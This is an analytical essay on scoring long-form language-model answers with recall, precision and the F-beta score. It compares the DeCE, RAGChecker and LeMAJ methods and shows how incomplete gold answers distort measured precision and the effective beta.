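# Scoring generated answers by recall and precision, and the case for weighting recall

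## Recall, precision and the F-beta score

Recall and precision measure the quality of a written answer against a standard. Recall is the share of the required content that the answer contains. Precision is the share of the answer's statements that the standard supports. Both come from research on document search, and researchers now use them to score the long answers that language models write to questions in law, medicine and other professions. The F-beta score combines the two into one number, and its parameter, beta, sets the weight of recall relative to precision.

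*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a method for scoring legal answers, gives the example of a lawyer who asks whether a $2 billion purchase of a competitor triggers antitrust filing duties in California. A useful answer has to combine statutes, regulations and case law. An answer can fail by omitting a duty that applies, so that the client never files, or by asserting a duty, deadline or precedent that the law does not support. Many answers do some of both, and correcting one fault can worsen the other, because an answer that cites more authorities covers more of the relevant law but also has more chances to be wrong.

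*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from medicine on how often each failure could do serious damage. The researchers took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, added 1,000 variants, and had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. They then scored the advice of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Recall was lower than precision for nearly every model. A hypothetical adviser who avoided wrong recommendations by recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

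I don't think the 80% figure alone is an argument for weighting recall more heavily. If a system seldom recommends anything harmful, most of its errors will be omissions, however much or little harm each omission does. Wu and colleagues gave severe errors of both kinds more weight than mild ones, but they weighted recall and precision equally.

### From an answer to two numbers

Scoring starts from a gold answer, the reference answer that an expert has written. The scorer draws criteria from it. A criterion is one checkable requirement that a good answer must satisfy, for instance that it names the controlling statute. The scorer also splits the generated answer into claims, each of them a statement that someone could check separately. A judge model, meaning a language model that does the marking, then decides whether the answer satisfies each criterion and whether the gold answer, or some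 other body of evidence, supports each claim. The two measures follow by counting:

Recall (R) = criteria that the answer satisfies ÷ all criteria

Precision (P) = claims that the reference or evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Suppose the gold answer to the California question yields six criteria, and a generated answer satisfies five of them. Its recall is 5/6, or 0.83. If the same answer makes ten claims and the gold answer supports six of them, its precision is 6/10, or 0.60.

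In *XQDT* (2026), a metric for texts that describe structured data, omitting a fact lowers only recall, adding an unsupported fact lowers only precision, and stating a fact incorrectly lowers both. A wrong filing deadline in a legal answer would usually lower both too, because the answer misses the criterion about the deadline and makes a claim that the gold answer does not support.

Neither recall nor precision is enough on its own. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, points out that a model can state one safe fact, omit everything else and earn a precision of 1.0. A model that makes as many claims as it can may score well on recall just as easily.

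Precision also counts every failed claim equally, however important the claim is. One of Santillana's examples is an explanation by GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, of a pit-stop duel in a Formula 1 race. The timing data supported six of its eight claims, a precision of 0.75. The model gave both drivers' pit laps correctly but said that the tactic under discussion had failed, when the data showed that it had worked. That error concerned the main point of the explanation, but it lowered precision by 0.125, the same as a slip about a tyre would have.

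Precision depends on whether the gold answer supports a claim, not on whether the claim is true. If the gold answer leaves out a correct and relevant precedent, a model that cites that precedent loses precision.

### The formula and its weights

The F-beta score combines the two numbers as follows:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, this is the F1 score. For the California answer, F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.83 ÷ (0.60 + 0.83) = 0.70. With β = 2, the same answer gets F2 = 5 × 0.60 × 0.83 ÷ (4 × 0.60 + 0.83) = 0.77, which is higher because its recall is higher than its precision. At β = 0 the score equals precision, and as β grows it approaches recall.

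An equivalent form makes the weights visible:

1/F-beta = w/P + (1 − w)/R, where w = 1/(1 + β²)

Here w is the weight on precision and 1 − w is the weight on recall. The table gives both weights for the usual values of beta, along with the scores of the California answer and of a mirror-image answer with recall 0.60 and precision 0.83.

| β | Weight on recall | Weight on precision | Score at R = 0.83, P = 0.60 | Score at R = 0.60, P = 0.83 |
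|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

F1 gives the two answers the same score. F2 scores the more complete one much higher, and at β = 5 the score is close to recall. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) argue from ties like this that nobody should report an F score without its precision and recall.

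The weights grow with the square of beta, which surprises people who have read that β = 2 makes recall "twice as important". That reading goes back to the inventor of the measure. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, wanted a parameter for a user who cares β times as much about recall as about precision, and he had to say what that means. He defined it by a trade. At some ratio between the two numbers, the user would be indifferent between a small gain in recall and an equal gain in precision, and that ratio is the relative importance. A small gain in recall raises F-beta in proportion to β²/R², and a small gain in precision raises it in proportion to 1/P². The two are equal when R = βP. (The chapter prints the ratio the other way up, as P/R = β, but its own formula gives R/P = β.)

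Under F2, a user is indifferent between small, equal gains in recall and precision when recall is twice precision. In the California answer, recall is only about 1.4 times precision, so a small gain in recall would raise F2 about twice as much as an equal gain in precision. Under F1, the gain in recall would raise the score only about half as much as the gain in precision. Beta fixes the ratio of recall to precision at which the two gains are worth the same, but at any other ratio their relative value also depends on the answer. Christen and colleagues consider this a weakness because, when F1 is rewritten as an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall, the weights differ from one system to the next.

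### Why a harmonic mean

F-beta is a weighted harmonic mean. It averages the reciprocals of precision and recall, then takes the reciprocal of the result. This keeps a high value on one measure from making up for a very low value on the other. For example, an answer to the California question that makes a single safe claim and satisfies one of the six criteria has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.17. The ordinary average is 0.58, which suggests a middling answer, whereas F1 is 0.29 and F2 is 0.20.

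Van Rijsbergen based his argument on an assumption about users, which he called decreasing marginal effectiveness: someone may give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but refuse to make the same trade again. If one plots recall against precision and joins the points that such a user finds equally good, the lines curve towards the origin. The harmonic mean produces lines of that shape. He stated the measure as E = 1 − F, so lower was better. According to Christen and colleagues, the present formula got the name "F-measure" in 1992, at a conference that evaluated systems for extracting information from text.

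Christen and colleagues do not find the argument compelling, because the geometric mean (the square root of P × R) also produces lines that curve the right way. The assumption about users therefore does not single out the harmonic mean, and they call the choice arbitrary. They add that precision and recall each estimate a real probability, while their harmonic mean does not and is only a convenient summary.

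*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) examines scores used to rank classifiers, which are programs that sort items into two classes. Ranking by F-beta satisfies a set of axioms for meaningful performance rankings at every value of beta, while ranking by the arithmetic or geometric mean of precision and recall does not. The paper also proves that as beta rises from zero, the F-beta ranking changes from the precision ranking to the recall ranking through the fewest possible swaps of neighbouring classifiers. This second result depends only on F-beta being a mean of precision and recall, so it should also apply to scoring written answers. I would be more careful about applying the axioms there, because they concern classifiers.

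The same work shows how a standard value of beta can mislead. Depending on beta, F-beta could produce 44 different rankings of the 16 entries in a medical imaging contest. The ranking halfway between those for precision and recall came at β = 0.43. From about β = 1.5 upwards, the ranking was identical to ranking by recall, so F2 would have added nothing to recall, and even the F1 ranking was closer to recall's than to precision's. The effect of a given beta therefore depends on the systems being compared, and a benchmark that adopts F2 as a moderate preference for recall may get a much stronger one. The halfway ranking is neutral between precision and recall, but it is not necessarily the right one, because it does not account for how much an omission or a false statement harms the reader.

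### Comparing a score with expert judgement

The F-beta formula does not determine which beta to use, so researchers often rely on expert judgements. Experts either give each answer one overall mark (a holistic grade) or judge its recall and precision separately, in which case the researchers combine the two judgements into a score. The researchers then calculate how closely each automatic metric follows this expert target, usually with one of three correlation coefficients. All three range from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement.

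- Pearson's r compares the scores themselves and measures how nearly they fall on a straight line when one plots them against each other. A metric that gives every answer exactly half the expert's mark still has an r of 1, so a high r does not mean that the metric's level is right.
- Spearman's ρ replaces the scores with their ranks and then does the same calculation.
- Kendall's τ works on pairs of answers. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that the metric and the experts put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

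If experts rank four answers A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them A, C, B, D, the metric reverses one of the six pairs. For this one disagreement, Kendall's τ is 0.67 and Spearman's ρ is 0.80, so a τ value should not be compared with a ρ value.

Researchers must also choose what to correlate. They can pool all the answers from all the systems, correlate the systems' scores on each question separately and average the results, or average each system's scores and correlate the averages. The choice matters because a metric can be good at telling strong systems from weak ones but poor at telling good answers from bad ones. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, combined four groupings with the three coefficients and applied the resulting 12 measures to 32 automatic metrics. On a standard collection of news summaries, no two measures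 ranked the metrics in exactly the same order, and they disagreed more when their groupings differed. Pearson's r over the pooled answers separated the metrics best and gave the most stable rankings. A finding that F2 agrees with experts better than F1 therefore applies to a particular coefficient, grouping and expert target, and may not hold if any of these changes.

Someone might set beta above 1 for either of two reasons. Omissions may harm the reader more than unsupported claims do, so the weight reflects the answer's purpose. This could be true for a lawyer even when the gold answer is exhaustive. Or measured precision may be less trustworthy than measured recall, because the gold answer is incomplete and the judge model marks correct claims as unsupported. A higher beta then makes the score depend less on precision. The author of a benchmark with thin references could have this second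 reason even if omissions were no more harmful than unsupported claims. Evidence is needed to determine when either reason is strong enough to justify giving recall more weight, and how much more.

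## How an answer is split and scored: the DeCE method

Yu and colleagues set beta to 2 for legal answers largely because they trusted their precision scores less than their recall scores. Whether that was sound depends on how their method calculates the two scores. The method, DeCE (Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation), comes from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. The team tested it on 224 questions about US state and federal law, each with a gold answer by expert attorney editors.

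A judge model (here Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) uses a separate prompt for each of four jobs: listing the criteria, marking the answer against them, listing the answer's claims and checking those claims.

### Required and Helpful Information

Each gold answer has two parts. Required Information is what an answer must contain to be complete, such as the governing statute. Helpful Information supports or illustrates the main points, and is mostly case law. This division follows how lawyers rank sources. A statute outranks a regulation, a regulation outranks a case, and a binding decision outranks a persuasive one. Hundreds of cases may bear on one question, and a lawyer picks a few.

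DeCE takes its criteria from the Required part only, but it checks claims against both the Required and Helpful parts. A good answer therefore doesn't lose recall for citing one helpful case and leaving out another, or lose precision for citing a case that the expert listed as helpful. This lets an editor add a case to the Helpful part to protect the precision of answers that cite it, without lowering the recall of answers that leave it out.

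The drawback is that recall cannot distinguish an adequate answer from a rich one. An answer that states only the requirements and one that also cites the best supporting cases both have a recall of 1.0.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of language models developed by Thomson Reuters, recommends the same division for other fields with a clear ranking of sources, such as medicine, where a clinical guideline outranks a case report. For fields without such a ranking, it suggests grading each item as must-have, should-have or nice-to-have and computing recall as a weighted sum. DeCE itself has no grades within the Required part, so the governing statute counts the same as any other required item. Its two classes resemble the "vital" and "okay" facts that assessors distinguished in TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems.

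### The recall score

If the judge model finds k criteria, c₁ to cₖ, then:

Recall = (1/k) × Σ satisfies(answer, cᵢ)

The term inside the sum is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. There are no half marks.

In the paper's worked example, a question about medical malpractice suits in Minnesota yields four criteria. An answer must identify a particular 2007 decision, explain which statute governs dismissals for a vague expert affidavit, say that the plaintiff must serve one affidavit with the summons, and say that a second is due within 180 days. The generated answer meets three of the four criteria, so its recall is 0.75.

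The prompt for this step has several rules that affect the score:

- The wording of the answer does not matter, and neither does whether it puts a point positively or negatively.
- Implicit coverage counts. An answer satisfies a criterion if it captures the essential elements without spelling them out.
- Citing a relevant authority in an appropriate context also satisfies a criterion.
- When in doubt, the judge model gives a 0.

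The rule on implicit coverage makes the marking more lenient and the rule on doubt makes it stricter, so the result in a borderline case depends on which rule the judge model applies. The model is also prompted to quote the passages it bases each decision on, so a lawyer can check the marking.

DeCE never requires an answer to include helpful material, with one small exception. If the Required part itself refers to a supporting example, the judge model writes a criterion that requires an example. Any relevant example normally meets this criterion, so the answer still does not need to cite a particular helpful case.

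### The precision score

For precision, the judge model first lists the claims in the generated answer, which the paper calls elements. It may include only what the answer says explicitly. When the answer cites a case or statute, the judge model records the citation together with the proposition that the citation is supposed to support, so a real case cited for the wrong point can still fail. For m claims, e₁ to eₘ:

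Precision = (1/m) × Σ supported(eⱼ, gold answer)

Each term is again 1 or 0. In the Minnesota example, the gold answer supports four of the generated answer's six claims, so precision is 0.67.

The judge model marks precision by the same rules as recall. It counts implicit support and scores 0 when in doubt. A 0 for recall is correct when the generated answer doesn't mention a required point, but a 0 for precision may be wrong, because the judge may fail to find a claim in the gold answer only because the gold answer is incomplete.

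Yu and colleagues describe precision as a measure of both accuracy and relevance, but the prompt that checks the claims contains only the gold answer and the claims, not the question. The judge model therefore cannot assess relevance directly, and an irrelevant claim fails only because the gold answer does not contain it. As a result, a low precision score does not distinguish between errors, digressions and good material that the expert left out.

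Chen and colleagues count it as a strength that the recall and precision prompts run independently, so that a mistake in one does not affect the other. A flawed criterion, for example, cannot affect precision. But a mistake in the gold answer or a misreading by the judge model can affect both scores, since both depend on the same gold answer and the same judge.

### A question about late service in Florida

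One question in the DeCE dataset is about late service of court papers in Florida, meaning delivery after the deadline. Only the topic comes from the paper. The criteria, claims and cases below are invented to illustrate the scoring and are not a reliable guide to Florida law.

Suppose the gold answer's Required part yields four criteria, and its Helpful part describes one decision, Case A.

| Criterion | Satisfied? | Score |
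|---|---|---|
| States that the plaintiff has 120 days to serve the complaint | Yes | 1 |
| Names the court rule that sets the deadline | Yes | 1 |
| Says that the court must allow more time for good cause or excusable neglect | Yes | 1 |
| Says that the court may otherwise dismiss the case, and that the plaintiff may file it again | No | 0 |

The generated answer makes seven claims.

| Claim | Where the gold answer supports it | Score |
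|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff has 120 days to serve the complaint | Required part | 1 |
| A named court rule sets the deadline | Required part | 1 |
| The court must allow more time for good cause | Required part | 1 |
| The court must also allow more time for excusable neglect | Required part | 1 |
| In Case A, a court allowed more time without good cause | Helpful part | 1 |
| In Case B, another court did the same (correct) | Nowhere | 0 |
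| The plaintiff must ask for more time before the deadline passes (false) | Nowhere | 0 |

Recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and precision is 5/7, or 0.71. The F2 score is 0.74.

The answer has five supported claims but only three satisfied criteria, because the two claims about good cause and excusable neglect correspond to a single criterion and the claim about Case A corresponds to none. In textbook examples, precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of hits, so F1 can be computed from one table as 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). DeCE has no such table because its two numerators can differ. With two unsupported claims and one missed criterion, the formula would give 0.77 for five hits and 0.67 for three, while the harmonic mean of DeCE's precision and recall is 0.73.

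The F score is still a legitimate average of two proportions, but it depends on how finely the judge model divides the answer. If the judge had listed good cause and excusable neglect as one claim, precision for the same text would have been 4/6, or 0.67, and recall would not have changed.

This can happen between two runs on one answer. Yu and colleagues ran the listing steps at a temperature of 0.3, which allows some randomness in a model's output, and the marking steps at 0, which removes most of it. They reported single runs because the marking steps ran at zero temperature. That setting makes the marking of a given list more repeatable, but the list can still vary.

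The last two claims in the table lower the answer's precision equally, though one is a valid authority and the other is an error that could mislead a client. Deleting either would raise precision from 0.71 to 0.83, so a developer who trained a model to do well on this score would teach it to omit both kinds of claim.

### Expert review of the criteria

The judge model extracts the criteria from the gold answers, so recall depends on how accurately it does this. Legal experts reviewed all 979 criteria extracted for the 224 questions. They left 855 unchanged (87.33%), modified 117 (11.95%), rejected 7 (0.72%) and added 20 that the model had missed.

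- **Making a criterion more specific.** One criterion asked whether the answer identified the "substantial evidence" standard that Missouri appellate courts apply. The experts added that the courts apply it when upholding a lower court's findings.
- **Separating kinds of authority.** A criterion that asked for both statutory requirements and supporting case law became two, one for each.
- **Accepting other cases.** A criterion on municipal liability asked for *Sullivan v. Town of Acton* or *Canteen Corp. v. City of Pittsfield*. The experts extended it to any other relevant case that establishes the same principles.

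Yu and colleagues conclude that experts need only check the criteria lightly. This seems reasonable for an average over many questions but more doubtful for a single question, because 45.5% of the questions needed at least one change to their criteria. Questions had only 4.4 criteria on average, so one wrong mark on a typical question moves recall by almost a quarter.

Separating statutes from case law also changes the score of an answer that cites the statute but no case. Such an answer would probably have failed the original criterion, but now it meets one of two.

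The municipal liability example matters most for the choice of beta. It shows that an incomplete gold answer can distort recall as well as precision. Before the revision, an answer that cited a third, equally good case would have scored 0 on that criterion. The experts could correct this because the criteria form a short list that they can read in advance. The claims used to score precision come from the generated answers, so each new answer brings new claims, and this review did not cover them. An answer that cites the third case would now satisfy the recall criterion but could still lose precision for the same citation.

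Yu and colleagues propose two remedies but test neither. The judge model could accept a precedent that establishes the same rule as one in the gold answer, if it applies in the jurisdiction and is still good law. Or experts could review the authorities that DeCE often rejects and add the valid ones to the Helpful part. The second remedy makes good use of the Required–Helpful division, because it would raise precision without requiring other answers to cite those authorities. It would also make precision more reliable over time, which would weaken one reason for a high beta.

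### Counting all claims alike: RAGChecker

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for evaluating systems that retrieve documents before they answer. It splits both the generated answer and the gold answer into claims. Precision works as in DeCE, while recall is the share of the gold answer's claims that the generated answer supports. The overall score is F1, and as in DeCE, precision and recall count different things.

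RAGChecker differs from DeCE mainly in that it has no Helpful category and counts every claim in the gold answer equally towards recall. In the Florida illustration, suppose RAGChecker split the gold answer into six claims: the deadline, the rule, good cause, excusable neglect, dismissal and Case A. The generated answer covers five of them, so its recall is 0.83. Without its sentence on Case A, its recall would fall to 0.67, while its recall under DeCE would stay at 0.75.

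Yu and colleagues object that this ignores the ranking of legal sources, which is a convincing objection for law. They also object that RAGChecker relies on full gold answers, which take experts a long time to write. This objection is weaker, because DeCE also needs gold answers from experts, split into two labelled parts.

RAGChecker does diagnose failed claims better, because it compares them with the retrieved documents as well as the gold answer. The best system in the study used GPT-4 to write the answers, and on average the gold answers supported 62.0% of its claims. Another 32.4% were missing from the gold answers but present in the retrieved documents, and 5.7% appeared in neither. Ru and colleagues treat the 32.4% as noise that the model picked up from the documents. Some of it surely was noise, but some may have been correct and relevant.

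Ru and colleagues' definitions assume that the gold answer is complete and correct, but the way they built the gold answers gives little assurance of completeness. For most of the ten subject areas, GPT-4 expanded short human answers into long ones, and the researchers discarded any long answers that contained claims the source passages did not support. This filter does not catch omissions, which make precision too low. Ru and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores treat a claim that contradicts the gold answer the same as one that the gold answer does not mention.

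### Separating false from irrelevant claims: LeMAJ

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, make the distinction that DeCE and RAGChecker don't. The team, from Amazon Web Services and the legal technology company Robin AI, asked four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers typically broke it into assertions, checked each one against the contract, asked whether it was relevant, and then looked for omissions.

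LeMAJ imitates this process for questions about contracts. In one prompt, a judge model splits the answer into "legal data points" and labels each one incorrect if it is false, correct if it is true and helps to answer the question, or irrelevant if it is true but doesn't help. The judge model then adds any important points that the answer left out and labels them missing. A gold answer is optional, since the judge model can work from the contract. Working without one avoids the problem of incomplete gold answers, but the judge model then has to determine what a complete answer would contain.

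Three scores follow from the labels:

Precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)

Recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)

Correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

Here precision and recall share a numerator, so F1 comes from a single set of counts, but points labeled "incorrect" enter neither score. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about payment terms contains two correct points and one irrelevant point, and omits one point. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67, and correctness is 1.0. If the answer also contained three false statements about late fees, correctness would fall to 0.40 and the other scores would stay the same. A false statement lowers precision and recall only when it replaces a correct one, because the number of correct points then falls.

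The table shows how the three methods treat the same faults, assuming that the judge model marks accurately.

| Feature of the answer | DeCE | RAGChecker | LeMAJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An additional false claim | Lowers precision | Lowers precision | Lowers correctness only |
| A true but irrelevant claim that the gold answer lacks | Lowers precision | Lowers precision | Lowers precision |
| A correct, relevant claim that the gold answer lacks | Lowers precision | Lowers precision | Counts as correct |
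| No mention of a helpful but inessential point in the gold answer | No effect | Lowers recall | No effect unless the judge model considers it an important omission |

Enguehard and colleagues suggest giving recall more weight when omissions matter most. In LeMAJ, this would change how much omissions count relative to irrelevant content. No value of beta, which sets the weight of recall, would make LeMAJ's F score sensitive to additional false statements, so anyone who uses the score for legal advice also has to report correctness.

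Leaving incorrect points out of the precision denominator makes little difference overall in the paper's data. Human reviewers labelled 901 points correct, 24 incorrect, 362 irrelevant and 857 missing. The pooled counts give a precision of 0.71, or 0.70 if the denominator includes the incorrect points. A system that made more false statements would benefit more from the exclusion.

A bigger concern is that F1 depends on judging relevance, which lawyers agree on least. When two lawyers reviewed the same 150 answers, splitting the answers into points raised their agreement on correctness from 0.77 to 0.88. Their agreement on relevance, which in this study included omissions, rose only from 0.53 to 0.54.

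The choice of judge model affected the scores much more than the missing term in the formula did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels give a pooled precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50, close to the human figures of 0.71 and 0.51. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, labelled far more points correct and none incorrect, and its labels give a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.73. Sonnet's labels still differed from the human ones on individual points. A review found 212 errors in its labelling, 34 of them because it had split a point more finely than the human reviewers had.

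## Theory: what beta does when precision is mismeasured

Once an expert has written the gold answer, the scorer has a fixed list of criteria and can check every one to measure recall. Precision is harder to measure because no reference contains every true statement that people could make about a subject. When a claim is missing from the gold answer, the scorer can't tell from its absence whether it is false.

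Voorhees (2003), in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, found this difference when testing systems on questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" Assessors agreed well enough on which facts a good definition needs for her to compute recall. But they could not count all the facts in a system's response, so she had no denominator for precision. Judge models now provide that count by splitting the answer into claims. But they have no complete list of true claims to check against, so the numerator, the number of claims judged correct, can be too low.

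Omissions from the reference can lower a score substantially. In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) trained a model to fill gaps in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. One test question asked for sports at the 1956 Summer Olympics, and the reference listed only swimming and sailing. The model ranked water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping above both. All four were at the Games, but the reference omitted them, and the model scored 0.20 out of 1. When the researchers checked its first 30 predictions and added the missing sports to the reference, the score rose to 0.82. Their metric was based on the ranks of the listed answers, so the size of the drop does not carry over to precision, but the cause does, since both metrics count a true statement as false if the reference lacks it.

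### Measured precision as a product

Let p be the answer's true precision, meaning the share of its claims that are correct and relevant. Let c be the share of those correct claims that the gold answer lists. If the judge model accepts every listed claim and rejects all others, then:

Measured precision = c × p

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 18 of them correct, and the gold answer lists nine of those 18. Then true precision p is 0.90, the share c of correct claims that the gold answer lists is 0.50, and measured precision is their product, 0.45. In practice the product is only approximate, because judge models also accept some false claims and miss some listed ones.

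The same model appears in research on positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers on data where only some of the positive examples, and none of the negative ones, are labelled. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases, though a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes. They call c the label frequency. If the labelled examples are a random sample of the positives, an example's chance of being labelled is c times its chance of being positive, so ranking examples by either probability gives the same order.

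A constant c has a similar effect on written answers. If c is 0.50 throughout, systems with true precision of 0.90 and 0.80 have measured precision of 0.45 and 0.40. Both scores are far too low, but they are in the right order. The systems are harder to tell apart, however, because the gap between them has halved and chance has more influence on each score. If each correct claim has an independent 50% chance of being in the gold answer, telling these two systems apart takes about eight times as many claims as it would with a complete reference.

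### When c varies

If c differs between the systems being compared, their measured order may no longer be correct. For example, a system with true precision of 0.90 and c of 0.50 has a measured precision of 0.45, lower than the 0.56 measured for a system with true precision of 0.70 and c of 0.80.

Error in measured precision matters less when it varies between questions than when it varies between systems. If every system answers the same questions, an incomplete gold answer lowers all their scores on that question, and much of the error cancels when one compares their averages, though not when one compares scores across subjects. *A thorough analysis of the contribution of experimental, derived and sequence-based predicted protein-protein interactions* describes a case from biology. Researchers know much more about the proteins of yeast than about those of tomato, so a correct prediction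 about a tomato protein is much more likely to count as false. A legal benchmark could have the same problem if its editors wrote full answers for New York and short ones for Wyoming.

Variation between systems has at least two likely causes, one of which is answer length. If a gold answer supports at most nine separate claims, c can reach 1 for an answer with nine correct claims but cannot exceed 0.50 for an answer with 18. This penalizes longer answers, which also tend to have higher recall.

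The other cause is the choice of material. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that labelled examples are often easier to obtain or more obviously positive. An expert who writes a gold answer probably also picks well-known authorities first. A system that cites the leading case will then have a higher c than one that cites an equally valid but obscure case. Bekker and Davis call each true claim's probability of being listed its propensity score, and an answer's expected c is the average propensity score of its true claims.

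More test questions reduce random error but not the error caused by facts missing from the reference. Yang and colleagues analysed models that differed in how often their correct predictions were among the missing facts. Between two equally strong models, the one that found the missing facts more often generally had the lower expected score, and a larger test would only produce that wrong ranking more consistently. They also tested the effect of missing facts on an artificial family tree with 192,532 facts, for which they knew the complete truth. With a quarter of the facts removed at random, some stronger models scored below weaker ones, and the gaps between models' curves widened when the researchers chose the missing facts to match one model's predictions.

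Researchers often don't state the assumption that c is constant. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 papers that proposed positive-unlabelled classifiers. Of the 37 that reported an F score, five had tested only on data with truly unknown labels. None of the five mentioned that their scores were estimates, valid only if the labelled examples are representative.

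### What an incomplete gold answer does to recall

Recall can also be mismeasured if the expert forgets a requirement, because no criterion then checks whether an answer meets it. Suppose a good answer must meet five requirements and the gold answer lists four. An answer that meets three of the four has a measured recall of 0.75. Its true recall is 0.80 if it also meets the fifth requirement and 0.60 if it doesn't. In the first case, the answer gets no recall credit for meeting the fifth requirement, and it may lose precision because the gold answer doesn't support the claim that meets it.

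These errors can go in either direction, whereas omissions from the gold answer can only lower measured precision. If the listed requirements are a representative sample of all requirements, measured recall is right on average. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) rely on the same property in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. They estimate a classifier's recall directly from the labelled positives, but to estimate precision they also need the share of unlabelled examples that are positive.

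Even if measured recall is right on average, it is noisy when the expert lists only a few requirements. If an answer meets 75% of all the requirements an expert might have listed, and the expert lists four of them at random, measured recall has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Averaging over hundreds of questions makes it much more stable but doesn't remove bias. Models probably meet obvious requirements more often than obscure ones, so if experts tend to list the obvious ones, measured recall will be too high.

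### How the error reaches the F score

The reciprocal of F-beta is a weighted average of 1/P and 1/R, where P is precision and R is recall. The weight on 1/P is 1/(1 + β²), so an error in 1/P changes 1/F1 by 0.50 times the error and 1/F2 by 0.20 times the error. If an answer has recall and true precision of 0.90 but its precision is measured as 0.45, 1/P rises from 1.11 to 2.22, which adds 0.56 to 1/F1 and 0.22 to 1/F2. F1 therefore falls from 0.90 to 0.60, and F2 falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

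An error in 1/R, by contrast, counts for more as beta rises, with a weight of 0.50 under F1 and 0.80 under F2. If true recall is 0.60 and measured recall is 0.75, the error lowers 1/F1 by 0.17 and 1/F2 by 0.27. A higher beta therefore makes the score less sensitive to errors in precision but more sensitive to errors in recall, which is an improvement only if recall is measured more accurately than precision.

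The weight of 0.20 also makes F2 look safer than it is, because it applies to reciprocals, and the reciprocal of a small number changes quickly. For a small proportional change in precision, the proportional change in F-beta is smaller by this factor:

Precision's share = R ÷ (β²P + R)

Recall's share is the remainder. A share of 0.20 means that a 1% rise in precision raises the score by about 0.2%.

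| Measured precision | Recall | Precision's share under F1 | Precision's share under F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.225 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the last row, F2 is as sensitive to precision as F1 is when precision and recall are equal. An incomplete gold answer lowers measured precision, which makes F2 more sensitive to precision, so F2 protects least against this error when the gold answer is most incomplete. For DeCE, Yu and colleagues report a median recall of about 1 and a median precision of about 0.42 for two of the models they tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. At those values, precision's share under F2 is 0.37, nearly twice the nominal 0.20.

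If measured precision P is a constant c times true precision p, precision rankings stay the same but F rankings can change. Substituting c × p for P in the reciprocal formula and multiplying through by c shows that F-beta with measured precision ranks answers in the same order as an F score with true precision and a beta of β × √c. An incomplete gold answer therefore lowers the effective beta. If it lists half of every answer's true claims, F1 ranks answers as F0.71 would with a complete reference, and F2 ranks them as F1.41 would.

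For example, suppose one answer has a true precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.85, and another has 0.80 and 0.60. With a complete gold answer, the first has a slightly higher F1, at 0.70 against 0.69. With c at 0.50, measured precision halves to 0.30 and 0.40, and the second has the higher F1, at 0.48 against 0.44. Raising beta from 1 to 1.41 restores the original order.

### Two answers and a crossover

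In the next example, c differs between the two answers. Two systems answer a question whose gold answer yields ten criteria. Answer A is short and stays close to the gold answer. Answer B is longer and covers more of the criteria, but it makes 11 claims that the gold answer does not support. Suppose for now that nine of those 11 claims are correct, so that B's true precision is 0.90, the same as A's.

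| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 20 |
| Claims that the gold answer supports | 9 | 9 |
| True precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Measured precision | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| F1 from measured precision | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| F2 from measured precision | 0.73 | 0.75 |

B is the better answer because it has the same true precision as A and higher recall. Yet A scores much higher on F1, and B scores only slightly higher on F2. F1 ranks them wrongly because c differs between the two answers. If the gold answer had listed only half of A's true claims, as it did with B's, both answers would have had a measured precision of 0.45, and B would have scored higher at every beta above zero.

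The order changes at the beta where the two scores are equal. Setting the reciprocals equal gives:

1/P_A + β²/R_A = 1/P_B + β²/R_B

Collecting the terms in β² gives the crossover:

β² = (1/P_B − 1/P_A) ÷ (1/R_A − 1/R_B)

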